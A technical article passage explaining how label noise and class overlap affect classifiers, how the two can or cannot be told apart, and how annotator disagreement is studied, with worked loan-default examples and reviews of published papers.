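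Cannings and colleagues give an example in which 90% of cases are negative, the class centres are at −1 and +1 along one feature, and 30% of labels are flipped. The Bayes error is 7.0%. Nearest neighbours and the support vector machine come close to it in large samples, but linear discriminant analysis does not. Their formula gives linear discriminant analysis a boundary at 2.02 instead of 1.10 and a limiting error rate of 8.6%. The increase in overall error is small only because positives are rare, and the classifier misses 84% of them instead of 54%.

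Other methods also struggle with rare classes. Frénay and Verleysen describe a text-sorting experiment in which flipping 5% of labels sharply reduced the accuracy of three linear classifiers, which the experimenters attributed to very small classes. If 1% of documents belong to a topic and 5% of all labels are flipped, then 84% of the documents labelled with that topic do not belong to it. In theory the flips do not change the best boundary, but a small class has few examples from which to find it.

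The ranking of these methods varies between experiments, depending on the data, the kind of noise and settings such as k. In one comparison that Frénay and Verleysen review, naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, handled noise best and support vector machines handled it badly. In another, decision trees and nearest neighbours sometimes beat naive Bayes. With symmetric noise, at least, settings such as k can be chosen on noisy data, because the measured error increases linearly with the true error. Large neural networks can memorise individual wrong labels, and boosting gives increasing weight to examples that earlier models got wrong, including mislabelled ones.

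### Where the wrong labels lie

With more than two classes, a classifier can still learn the correct classes when most labels are wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly. Suppose there are ten classes that do not overlap, and 80% of the labels in each are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each of those gets 8.9% of the labels, so the true class, with 20%, is still the most common label. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call the noise rate above which this is no longer true the tipping point. For c classes and symmetric noise it is (c − 1)/c, or 90% for ten classes. If all the wrong labels from one class go to a single other class, the tipping point falls to 50%, because beyond that the wrong label is the majority.

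Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the difference. One method they tested was MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives MixUp's accuracy, measured against correct test labels, when the mislabeled training images from each class were assigned to one other class or spread across five.

| Noise rate | One other class | Five other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
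| 40% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 76.0% |

Noise that depends on the features can do harm far below these tipping points, and Oyen and colleagues show that the amount of harm depends on where the noise falls. Learning the wrong class for examples near the boundary adds few errors, because those examples are almost equally likely to belong to either class. In the running example, flipping every label in the 10% of the data nearest the boundary would raise the error rate from 15.9% to 16.9%. Flipping every label in the 10% with the highest x, which are almost all positive, would raise it to 25.6%, because the classifier would learn a false second boundary and classify the clearest positives as negative. The same number of symmetric flips would leave the best boundary unchanged.

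Oyen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two features and up to ten classes, training a small neural network on 100 examples per class. The most harmful noise was the kind their theory had identified, which mostly flips examples far from any boundary and gives each the label of the most plausible other class. It significantly lowered accuracy at noise rates of only 10% and 20%, while symmetric noise at those rates did little harm.

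The evidence from photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, noise based on each image's visual resemblance to other classes lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points more than class-conditional noise at a 20% noise rate, and by 1.0 point more at 40%. These figures are averages over four training methods designed to resist wrong labels and over the different ways of spreading the errors. Noise based on visual resemblance is not the worst case, and may be closer to the mistakes people make. The artificial experiments show how much damage badly placed noise can do, but they do not establish that ordinary labelling errors are placed that badly.

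### Chance in individual predictions

A classifier that stays accurate on average despite label noise may still be unreliable for particular people. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (2025), using five medical datasets with outcomes such as lung cancer and death in intensive care. They treated the existing labels as correct, then changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They trained one set of models without accounting for the noise and another with a training objective corrected using the known flip rates.

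The correction worked well on average. On the mortality data, with 40% of positive labels flipped, a simple linear model that ignored the noise had an error rate of 33.2% on the true training labels, compared with 19.4% for the corrected model. But both models had a regret of 19.5%. Regret is the researchers' term for the share of cases in which a prediction appears right but is wrong, or appears wrong but is right. With two classes, this happens exactly when the observed label is wrong, so the expected regret equals the noise rate whatever model is used.

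This is partly due to how the researchers define regret, and the corrected model may still be better for patients. Correction also changes the kind of misjudgement. On the lung cancer data at the highest noise level, predictions that were wrong but appeared right fell from 23.4% to 11.3% of cases. Even after correction, nobody can tell from the data which patients are affected, which Nagaraj and colleagues call a "lottery of mistakes". Since only positives were flipped, any negative label might be false. Even when just 5% of positives were flipped, more than half of the patients in each dataset had a label that might be wrong, although only 2% to 3% of labels actually were.

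Chance also affects predictions for new patients, because a different set of random labelling errors would have produced a different model. To estimate this effect, the researchers repeatedly guessed which labels were wrong, based on the known flip rates, and trained a new model on each corrected set. They rated predictions as least reliable for the cases these models often got wrong. On one dataset, with 20% of positives flipped, they withheld predictions for the 40% of cases rated least reliable. The error rate on the rest was 6.6% lower than when they used a single model's own confidence to decide which predictions to withhold. The method requires the flip rates to be known, at least approximately, so a hospital with only the noisy records would first have to estimate them.

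## What does class overlap do to a classifier, and what can be done about it?

Class overlap sets a lower limit on a classifier's error rate, the Bayes error, which neither more data nor a better algorithm can reduce. A learning algorithm can also easily do worse than that limit in the region where the classes overlap. If one class is also rare, even the best classifier may miss most of that class's members. Only new information lowers the limit, but some ways of handling the uncertain cases are better than others.

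### The limit and the excess above it

Where the posterior of the positive class is p, the better prediction errs with probability min(p, 1 − p) and the worse one with probability max(p, 1 − p). The difference is |2p − 1|. A classifier's error rate is therefore

error rate = Bayes error + E[D × |2p − 1|]

Here D is 1 for cases where the classifier makes the worse prediction and 0 for the rest, and E is the average over all cases. More data can shrink the second term but not the first.

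In the running example, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.5 makes the classifier predict the less likely class for 12% of cases. This raises the chance of error in those cases by 24 percentage points on average, so the overall error rate is 2.9 points above the Bayes error of 15.9%. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the nearest training case even when that label is atypical, which puts its error rate 6.6 points above the Bayes error however large its training set.

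A close fit to the training data can thus be a bad sign where classes overlap. Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, showed this for models that predict a number instead of a class. They added noise to a known function and calculated how closely any model could fit data with that much ambiguity. Models they tuned to fit the training data more closely than that had much larger errors on new data than models that stayed within the calculated range.

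### Overlap combined with class imbalance

Denil and Trappenberg (2010), in *Overlap versus Imbalance*, tested how overlap, class imbalance and the two together affect support vector machines. They generated points in a square divided into four vertical bands that alternated between the two classes, so only a point's horizontal position carried information about its class. To create overlap, they let neighbouring bands spread into each other, from level 0, where the classes were separate, to level 1, where both classes filled the square evenly. They varied the majority class's share of the data from 50% to 95% and the training set from 25 to 6,400 examples. They measured performance by F1 for the minority class, where 1 is perfect.

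Overlap alone lowered F1 linearly from nearly 1 to about 0.5. An ideal classifier would show the same decline, because it can only guess where two equally common classes overlap completely. Imbalance alone greatly reduced performance when the training set was small, since a 5% minority of 25 examples is only about one example. When the training set was large, even a 95% majority made hardly any difference.

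Denil and Trappenberg then increased overlap and imbalance together and compared the scores with those predicted by adding the two separate effects. With large training sets, the scores were far lower than predicted. F1 fell steeply once overlap exceeded about 0.6 and the majority class's share exceeded about 0.78. They called this the breaking point, found that it barely changed as the training set grew, and attributed it to a systematic weakness of support vector machines.

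No classifier could do well on this combination of overlap and imbalance. At the experiment's final setting, both classes fill the square evenly and 95% of points belong to the majority, so a point's position is no help in predicting its class. The best possible F1 is then about 0.10, achieved by predicting the minority class for every point. The separate effects add up to about 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that overlap and imbalance compound each other, but not that support vector machines handle the combination badly.

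The normal curves show the same interaction without any learning. If only 10% of cases are positive, the best classifier misses 54% of them, up from 16% when the classes are equally common. If the class centres were at −3 and +3, so that the classes hardly overlapped, the same imbalance would raise the share missed only from 0.1% to 0.4%. A rare class is hard to recognise mainly where it overlaps with a common one, because the common class is the better guess there. *Support Vector Machine Failure in Imbalanced Datasets* describes an extreme case in which training fails and the machine assigns every example to one class.

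### Why the number of support vectors rose

Denil and Trappenberg also counted support vectors, the training examples that a support vector machine keeps to define its boundary. These examples lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. When the classes were separate, the machine kept very few. As overlap increased, it kept a much larger share of the training set, although the best boundary was no more complicated.

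Overlap produces many support vectors however good the boundary is, because every training example on the wrong side of the boundary is a support vector by definition. In the running example, the best boundary is a single point, yet about 1,000 of the 6,400 training examples lie on the wrong side of it. That share depends on the amount of overlap, not the amount of data, so four times as much data produces about four times as many support vectors. They make the classifier larger and slower, but they aren't evidence that its boundary is contorted.

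The count also helps to explain the breaking point, which coincided with a peak in the number of support vectors. Suppose a share s of each class lies in the mixed region at overlap level s. The most accurate classifier assigns the whole region to the majority, so its errors are the minority examples there. These make up s(0.5 − 0.45s) of the data, because the minority's share fell from 50% to 5% as s rose from 0 to 1. This error rate peaks at an overlap of 0.56 and a majority share of 0.75, close to the observed 0.6 and 0.78. The peak's position therefore probably reflects how Denil and Trappenberg varied overlap and imbalance together, and would change if they were combined differently.

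The results in *Overlap versus Imbalance* do not support the claim in its abstract that more training data can make a classifier perform worse when classes overlap. According to the paper's analysis, more data reduced the harm from overlap alone. When classes were both overlapping and imbalanced, larger training sets gave higher scores before the breaking point and equally poor scores after it. Only the number of support vectors and the gap between the combined score and the sum of the separate effects got worse with more data. *On the joint-effect of class imbalance and overlap* (Santos, Abreu and colleagues, 2022), a review of two decades of such experiments, nevertheless repeats the claim in its summary table.

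### Measuring overlap

Denil and Trappenberg knew how much overlap their data had because they had created it. Real data has no agreed measure of overlap, and Santos and colleagues conclude that overlap has no agreed mathematical definition either. The common measures describe different things and can contradict one another.

Feature-based measures compare the distributions of the classes along each feature. One of the oldest, Fisher's ratio, divides the squared distance between the class means by the sum of the class variances, so a low value suggests heavy overlap. The ratio is 2 for the two normal curves but only 0.46 for Denil and Trappenberg's four bands, even at overlap level 0, where a classifier can separate the classes perfectly. It doesn't account for each class occupying two separate bands.

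Nearest-neighbour measures use the labels around each example and can follow such shapes. The R-value is the share of examples that have more than a chosen number of neighbours from another class, and it depends heavily on that number. In a very large sample from the normal curves, 50% of examples have at least one of their five nearest neighbours in the other class, but only 18% have at least three. Wrong labels also raise the R-value, since a mislabelled example usually has a different label from its neighbours.

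Other researchers measure overlap by the area that two classes share. Santos and colleagues discuss an artificial dataset of 500 points in which each class fills a square and 40% of each square overlaps with the other. If the majority outnumbers the minority by 4 to 1, about 40 minority points lie in the shared area. At 8 to 1, about 22 do. The area measure is 40% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the fall in Bayes error from 8% to 4.4%. That fall doesn't mean the minority class is easier to detect, because the best classifier still finds only 60% of it.

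Two experiments with the same reported "degree of overlap" may therefore differ greatly in how hard the classes are to separate. Santos and colleagues also note that the early experiments all used artificial data, mostly with two features. They point out that another review, Vuttipittayamongkol (2021), *On the class overlap problem*, also calls for a standard measure.

### Estimating the Bayes error

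The Bayes error is more useful for deciding whether to keep improving a classifier, because it sets the highest accuracy any classifier can reach. But it depends on the true posteriors, which nobody knows for real data.

The oldest approach uses nearest neighbours. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, the error rate of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is at most twice the Bayes error. The 22.5% rate in the running example would place the Bayes error between 11.3% and 22.5%. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compares refined versions of this method with others on artificial data whose Bayes error can be calculated. It measures how many examples an estimator needs for 95% of its estimation errors to fall within a range of 5 percentage points.

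Nearest-neighbour estimates were the best overall, but they needed at least 1,000 examples per class even with very few features. For two simple clusters with ten features, they needed 2,500. In the hardest layout, where the classes formed nested spheres, 2,500 examples per class were enough for only four features. With 12 features, the best estimator's errors ranged from about −7 to +7 points. A bank with dozens of facts about each applicant could not use such an estimate to determine whether its classifier could still improve by two points.

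Another approach uses soft labels instead of features. A soft label gives a probability for each class, often the share of several human labellers who chose it. If the soft labels equal the true posteriors, the average of min(p, 1 − p) estimates the Bayes error, where p is the probability of one of the two classes. For four loan applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2)/4, or 27.5%.

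Too few votes make this estimate too low. If three people label an image that is equally likely to belong to either class, they all agree a quarter of the time, and the average minority share is 25% instead of 50%. Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks quickly as votes are added when most examples are clear. For CIFAR-10 with the classes merged into animals and vehicles, and about 50 votes per image, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with the previous bound of 56 points.

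A more serious problem is that human uncertainty may differ from the uncertainty in the task. Ushio and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error from the votes in CIFAR-10H, whose labellers saw only the shrunken pictures, and got a figure higher than the 0.05% error that an existing network had achieved. They corrected the votes with isotonic calibration, which sorts the examples by their soft labels and finds the rising sequence of probabilities that best fits the original CIFAR-10 labels. This works if the votes at least rank the images correctly.

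Calibrated soft labels can still give a poor estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose two equally common classes are perfectly separable, but every soft label is 0.5. Those labels are calibrated, because half of the examples are positive, yet they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. To compare calibration methods on real data, Ushio and colleagues replaced known fractions of the labels at random and checked whether each estimate rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most datasets, while beta calibration, another popular method, often did badly.

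That check works because random label noise predictably raises the Bayes error of the observed labels. In the running example, 20% symmetric noise would raise it from 15.9% to 29.5%. An estimate of Bayes error based on noisy labels therefore counts label noise as overlap, and someone who relies on it may give up on errors that better labels would fix.

Gottschling and colleagues calculate limits on a classifier's accuracy before any training. Their method groups each example with others closer than a chosen distance, then finds the share K of pairs within groups that have different labels. The best possible accuracy on the grouped data lies between 1 − K and 1 − K/2. In a group of eight cats and two dogs, for example, 36% of pairs have different labels, so the limits are 64% and 82%. Predicting "cat" every time gives 80%, which falls within them.

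For the CIFAR-10 test images, the method gives accuracy limits of 83.8% to 91.9%, although good networks have exceeded 99% for years. Networks can exceed these limits because the limits apply to a constructed dataset in which images also receive their neighbours' labels. The gap still shows how much the limits depend on the choice of distance. Gottschling and colleagues used a general-purpose measure of image similarity that can put a cat and a dog in the same group even if people easily tell them apart. For simpler images, the limits were closer to what networks achieve. They ranged from 96.9% to 98.4% for EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs.

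### New features

How much a new feature lowers the Bayes error depends on what the existing features already reveal. In the running example, adding a second measurement halves the Bayes error if the two measurements are independent within each class, but lowers it only to 14.6% if their correlation within each class is 0.8. A bank that already knows an applicant's salary will learn little from her income tax bill, but may learn a lot from her employment history.

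Santos and colleagues report that as the number of features rose in artificial experiments, classifiers generally did better and overlap seemed to disappear. But the class structure in those experiments was designed to extend into every new dimension. Real features may be less informative, so the results give little reason to collect features indiscriminately.

### Removing majority examples

When the rare class matters most, a common response is undersampling, or training on only some of the majority-class examples. Suppose defaults are the positive class and make up 10% of loans, with the same two normal curves as before. The table shows the best boundary for the reduced training data and its results on all new loans, assuming a very large training set.

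| Repaid loans kept | Boundary | Defaults missed | Repaid loans rejected | Overall error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 0.57 |
| One third | 0.55 | 32.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.61 |
| One ninth | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 |

Undersampling the repaid loans makes the classifier catch more defaults but also reject more good customers. It adds no information, so it cannot reduce both kinds of error in this example, and balancing the classes completely gives a lower F1 than not undersampling. Undersampling has the same effect as deciding that a missed default costs more than a rejected good customer, so keeping one ninth of the repaid loans is right if a missed default costs nine times as much.

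If the bank knows these costs, it can keep all its data and predict "default" whenever the probability exceeds 10%. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the soft-label method to such cases. It averages the smaller of the two expected costs instead of min(p, 1 − p), and this average is the lowest cost any classifier can achieve.

Undersampling only in the overlap region discards less data. Keeping one ninth of the repaid loans between −0.5 and 1.5, and all of them elsewhere, also puts the boundary at 0, but discards 27% of repaid loans instead of 89%. Both kinds of undersampling distort the predicted probabilities, which the bank must correct before using them to set interest rates. Methods that find the overlap region by looking for majority examples with minority neighbours are also vulnerable to label noise, because one false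 "default" among good customers can cause them to remove correct records around it. Filters that delete overlap regions can do similar damage. Any such method needs testing on data that still contains the difficult cases, since future applicants will include them.

### Separate models for the overlap region

Some methods train one model for the clear cases and another for the overlap region. This can help if a single model is too simple. On Denil and Trappenberg's four bands without overlap, a single cut-off misclassifies a quarter of a balanced sample, while a separate cut-off for each half of the square classifies every case correctly. But a second model doesn't help when the features lack the information needed to separate the classes. In the running example, the best classifier errs on 38% of cases between −0.5 and 0.5, and a model trained only on that region would do no better.

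The best settings may still differ between regions. In the experiments that Santos and colleagues review, nearest-neighbour classifiers with a small k were better at recognising whichever class was rarer in the overlap region, while methods that fit one rule to all the data favoured the more common class. Santos and colleagues propose adjusting k to the local mix of classes as a direction for research. Dividing the data also leaves each model with fewer examples. And the rule that assigns a new case to a model can use only the case's features, so it can't apply measures such as the R-value, which need the case's label.

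### Abstaining and predicting probabilities

A classifier can also abstain on uncertain cases and refer them for review. If it abstains between −0.5 and 0.5 in the running example, it refers 24% of cases, and its error rate is 8.8% on the rest, compared with 15.9% when it classifies every case. Abstaining makes sense where the probability of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of a review. These cut-offs are right if a review costs 27% as much as an error and always gives the correct answer. A loan officer who sees only the same three figures would do no better than the classifier, so the reviewer needs new information, for example from a phone call to the employer.

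When no further information is available, a predicted probability is more useful than a class label alone. A model can still learn the posterior accurately when classes overlap. It may be unable to predict which of two identical applicants will default, but it can learn that 30% of such applicants do, and the bank can set the interest rate or loan size accordingly. The probabilities must also distinguish between applicants, because a model that gives everyone the average default rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bank choose between them.

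## Can noise and overlap be told apart from the data?

Features and a single label per example are not enough to tell label noise from class overlap. Telling them apart requires either an assumption about the classes and the errors, or more information, such as a careful recheck or several independent labels.

### One group, two explanations

Suppose a bank has data on a group of loan applicants with the same recorded income, debts and savings, and 70% of them are labeled "repaid" and 30% "defaulted". The labels may all be correct, in which case the classes overlap. Or every applicant may have repaid, and clerks entered a false "defaulted" on 30% of the records. A learning algorithm receives the same features and the same proportions of labels in both cases, so it can't respond differently to them, and a conclusion that is right in one is wrong in the other. Data on more loans would make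 the 70% figure more exact but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

Mixtures of noise and overlap fit the data equally well. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with the same numbers. If 70% of the group repaid, and the labels are wrong for 10% of the repaid loans and 23.3% of the defaulted ones, the share labelled "repaid" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233, which is again 70%.

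The ambiguity can extend to a whole dataset. In the running example, with normal curves centred on −1 and +1, all labels are correct and the Bayes error is 15.9%. Suppose instead that the true label is positive for every example above 0 and negative for every example below 0, and that the observed label at x is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(2|x|)), which is one half at the boundary and 12% at a distance of 1. The features and observed labels have exactly the same distribution as before, but now 15.9% of the labels are wrong and the Bayes error is zero. A test set from the same source has the same ambiguity.

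An algorithm can still find the confusing examples. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021) starts from the observation that, without information about true labels, confusing examples are much easier to find than mislabelled ones.

### Why the difference matters

Under either explanation, the best single guess for the group of applicants is "repaid", which disagrees with 30% of the observed labels. If the labels are correct, the guess is wrong for 30% of applicants, and no classifier with these features can do better. If the disagreement is all noise, the guess is always right, and further work on the classifier would be wasted.

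The probability of default is 30% if the labels are correct and zero if the recorded defaults are clerical errors. This difference affects the interest rate the bank should charge, and it can also reverse the decision to lend. If missed defaults are so costly that the bank rejects anyone with more than a 10% probability of default, it should reject the whole group in the first case and accept the whole group in the second.

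Rechecking 1,000 of these records would correct about 300 labels if the cause is label noise, and none if it is class overlap. If the cause is overlap, the bank should spend the money on a new feature instead.

### Assumptions about the classes

The simplest way to tell noise from overlap is to assume that the classes do not overlap, so that any disagreement among similar examples is noise. Diochnos shows that under this assumption, with symmetric noise, a separate set of examples is enough to estimate an upper bound on the noise rate. This works because any imperfect rule disagrees with more labels on average than a perfect rule, which disagrees only with the wrong ones. If the classes do overlap, the overlap is counted as noise, and changing labels to match the best rule introduces errors.

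Noise can be separated from overlap if the data contain anchor points, which are examples certain to belong to one class. The other examples can overlap to some extent. If noise is class-conditional, the error rates among the anchor points apply to all other examples too. Suppose that the bank's safest borrowers never default, yet 5% of them have the label "defaulted", and that its riskiest borrowers always default and always have that label. Then 5% of repaid loans have a wrong label and no defaulted loans do. By the formula for the posterior of the observed label, the true default rate in the 70/30 group is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 26%, so most of the disagreement comes from overlap.

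The bank can estimate the error rates from the highest and lowest predicted probabilities, without knowing in advance which borrowers are anchor points. Liu and Tao investigated this approach in 2016. But these extremes may depend on few examples, and the anchor points may not exist. If 5% of the safest borrowers really default, all the labels could be correct and the group's true default rate could be 30%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) acknowledges that its method has no theoretical guarantee unless every class has anchor points.

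In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) relied on a weaker condition than anchor points, called mutual irreducibility. It means that neither class's distribution of features can be written as a mixture of the other class's distribution and something else. The two normal curves meet this condition, although no example's class is certain, because the odds of the positive class, exp(2x), get arbitrarily close to zero on the left and grow without limit on the right. If the shares of wrong labels among examples labelled positive and among those labelled negative also add up to less than 1, the observed data determine both shares and both true distributions.

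Mutual irreducibility can fail for ordinary distributions. If the positive curve has a standard deviation of 2 and the negative one stays at 1, the positive curve is at least 26% as high as the negative one at every point, so it could be a mixture in which 26% of the examples are negative. Even if every label were correct, the method would put the share of wrong positive labels at 26%. This figure falls quickly as the classes move apart, and is only 0.1% with centres at −3 and +3.

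Blanchard and colleagues prove that, of all the solutions that fit the data, theirs has the highest total noise level. It therefore still gives an upper limit on class-conditional noise when mutual irreducibility fails.

All these uses of anchor points and irreducibility require class-conditional noise, which is most plausible when the errors arise before anyone looks at the example. Blanchard and colleagues, for example, wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays by the electrical pulses they cause in a detector. A source that emits neutrons also emits gamma rays, so up to about half of the pulses recorded from it may belong to the wrong class, whatever their shape. Class-conditional noise is less plausible when the errors are people's mistakes. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing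 photographs with naturally occurring label errors, rejected the assumption that errors are independent of the image.

Knowing how common the classes are helps only in a special case. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, consider class-conditional noise in which the two error rates add up to less than 1. If the true share of positives is s, the observed share is s′, and a fraction b of negatives have a positive label, the best classifier predicts "positive" where the posterior of the observed label exceeds

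(s′ + b(2s − 1))/(2s)

If the classes are equally common, s is one half and the threshold is s′, regardless of the unknown b. In the earlier example with 40% of positives mislabelled, 30% of labels are positive, and 0.3 is the threshold that restores the correct boundary. When 10% of loans truly default and 9.8% are labelled as defaults, the threshold is 0.49 if no repaid loans are falsely labelled "defaulted" and 0.41 if 2% are.

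In Bakshi and Maity's simulations, their method performed as well as a classifier trained on true labels when the classes were balanced, but a gap remained even in large samples when 35% of examples were positive. They also prove that the best classifier can never be determined from the data when there are three or more classes. For equally common classes, however, their proof permutes the meanings of three classes, which would not work if most labels in every class had to be correct.

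### Errors that depend on the example

If label error rates vary freely between examples, an anchor point shows only the error rate at that point. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that the worst-case excess error then cannot fall below a limit proportional to the average noise rate. Additional noisy data cannot remove this limit without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

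Several methods limit how the errors can vary. *MIND* (2026) assumes that each example's transition matrix is a weighted mixture of a few basic error patterns. It proves that these patterns can be recovered if the correct label dominates in each and the network learns a representation that separates suitable groups of examples. The anchor-point requirement then applies to the learned features instead of the original ones.

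*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) uses the distribution of the features as evidence about the true classes. This is reasonable for handwritten digits, where the writer's choice of digit determines the shape, but less so for loans, where income and debts come before the outcome. The paper claims only that the approach encourages identifiability. The noisy data alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because correct labels with overlapping classes would always fit the data equally well.

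### A trusted sample

Carefully checking a small random sample of labels provides the missing information directly. If 30% of the labels in the loan group were wrong, ten checks would find at least one error 97.2% of the time. Estimating the error rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 checks. If errors depend on the example, the result applies only to the group the sample came from, so covering 20 groups with the same precision would take about 6,400 checks.

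The checker needs outside evidence, such as the account statement. Someone who saw only the recorded features would sensibly label all the applicants "repaid", and 30% of the original labels would then look wrong even if they were all correct.

### Several labels per example

Repeated labelling can separate noise from overlap without a trusted judge if the labellers make independent mistakes. Suppose several clerks each read the account statement for every loan in the group. If the labels in the group differ only because of overlap, the clerks always agree about each loan. If they differ only because of noise, two clerks disagree about 42% of the loans. The table includes both cases and two mixtures of them.

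| Truly repaid | Repaid loans mislabelled | Defaulted loans mislabelled | One label "repaid" | Two labels both "repaid" | Three labels all "repaid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | – | 70% | 49.0% | 34.3% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 70% | 10% | 23.3% | 70% | 58.3% | 51.4% |
| 80% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 70% | 58.3% | 49.6% |

Two labels per loan are not enough to distinguish the mixtures in the last two rows. Each mixture has three unknowns (the share of loans repaid and the two error rates), but pairs of labels provide only two independent figures. A third label per loan provides a third figure. Distinguishing the two mixtures would then take roughly 300 loans with three labels each, even if these were the only possible explanations.

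Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, three independent and informative labels per example are necessary and sufficient to tell noise from overlap, except that the class names may be swapped. Their proof uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. With K classes and p labels per example, each label contributes at most K to a sum that must reach 2K + p − 1. Two labels contribute at most 2K, which is one too few, while three can contribute 3K, which is enough for any K of at least 2.

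Labellers also differ in skill. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives each labeller a separate transition matrix. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as a majority vote, from which it estimates the class shares and each labeller's error rates. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably. For example, three clerks might be right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with repayment and default equally common. If the best clerk says "repaid" and the others say "defaulted", a majority vote gives "defaulted". But the weights are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for repayment and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for default, so the probability that the loan was repaid is 80%.

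Both methods fail when annotators share the same mistakes. If 30% of the files contain a false default notice, every clerk who reads one of those files enters the same wrong label, and their perfect agreement looks like overlap with clean labels. The mistakes in CIFAR-10N cluster on particular images, which shows that independence can fail in practice. Three labels from one language model are even less likely to be independent. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* instead uses a small test with human annotators to estimate how ambiguous a task is.

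*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) uses the labels of an example's two nearest neighbours instead of collecting extra ones. This works if all three examples share a true class, but overlap prevents this. In the loan group with clean labels, three neighbouring loans would all be labelled "repaid" 34.3% of the time. The rate would be the same if every loan's true class were "repaid" and 30% of the labels were wrong.

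### When people disagree

Human disagreement makes noise and overlap harder to tell apart, because overlap in what labellers see can cause wrong labels. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 shrunken photographs. If 30% of people call a blurred cat a dog, those labels are wrong about the animal, but they also show that the picture resembles both classes. The vote shares equal the posterior only if people's uncertainty matches how often such pictures actually show each animal. Ushio and colleagues had to correct the raw votes, which suggests that the two don't match.

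Islam and colleagues can trace the cause of disagreement in their artificial benchmark because they can keep only images that every classifier in their pool labels correctly, then degrade them. Any new disagreement must come from the degradation. Some settings produced label distributions closer to those in CIFAR-10H than an existing artificial benchmark did. But we cannot tell from this resemblance why people disagreed about any particular photograph.

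In language tasks, more than one label may be right. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this legitimate variation from mistakes. Their task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items chosen from a collection known for disagreement, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

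In one item, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the statement followed from the text, another thought it contradicted the text, and two chose neither. The first two later rejected their own explanations, so both labels counted as errors, although two of the other annotators accepted the second annotator's explanation for a contradiction.

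By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. The items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so much of the disagreement remained. If a label instead counts as valid only when most of the other annotators accept its explanation, 27% are errors. The error rate therefore depends on who judges the labels. Self-review also misses any misunderstanding that an annotator repeats a month later.

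Finding the errors automatically was difficult. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by several measures and counted the errors among the 100 most suspicious. A random 100 would contain about 15 errors. The top 100 contained 18 to 24 when ranked by methods based on a network's training record, and 35 when ranked by the votes of 100 crowd workers. It contained 46 when ranked using GPT-4, a 2023 language model that was also given the explanations, and 47 when ranked by the other annotators' judgements. Nearly all the false alarms from GPT-4 and the human measures were valid labels for items with more than one valid answer. An unusual label is therefore weak evidence of a mistake in this kind of task.

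The procedure took each annotator about 41 hours, or nearly 20 minutes of combined work per item. *EVADE* (2025) instead uses language models to generate and validate explanations. That could save annotators time, but a model may not reproduce the range of human opinion. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports this problem for judgements about emotions.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data to find where the disagreement came from. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on their model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). They conclude that stable differences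 between annotators matter more than difficult items, which favours keeping the disagreement over replacing it with one consensus label.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the variation in self-rejection. Chew and colleagues also found that certain pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's explanations, but they point out that this could result from a shared shortcut or shared training as well as from a shared, legitimate interpretation.

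### Preference labels

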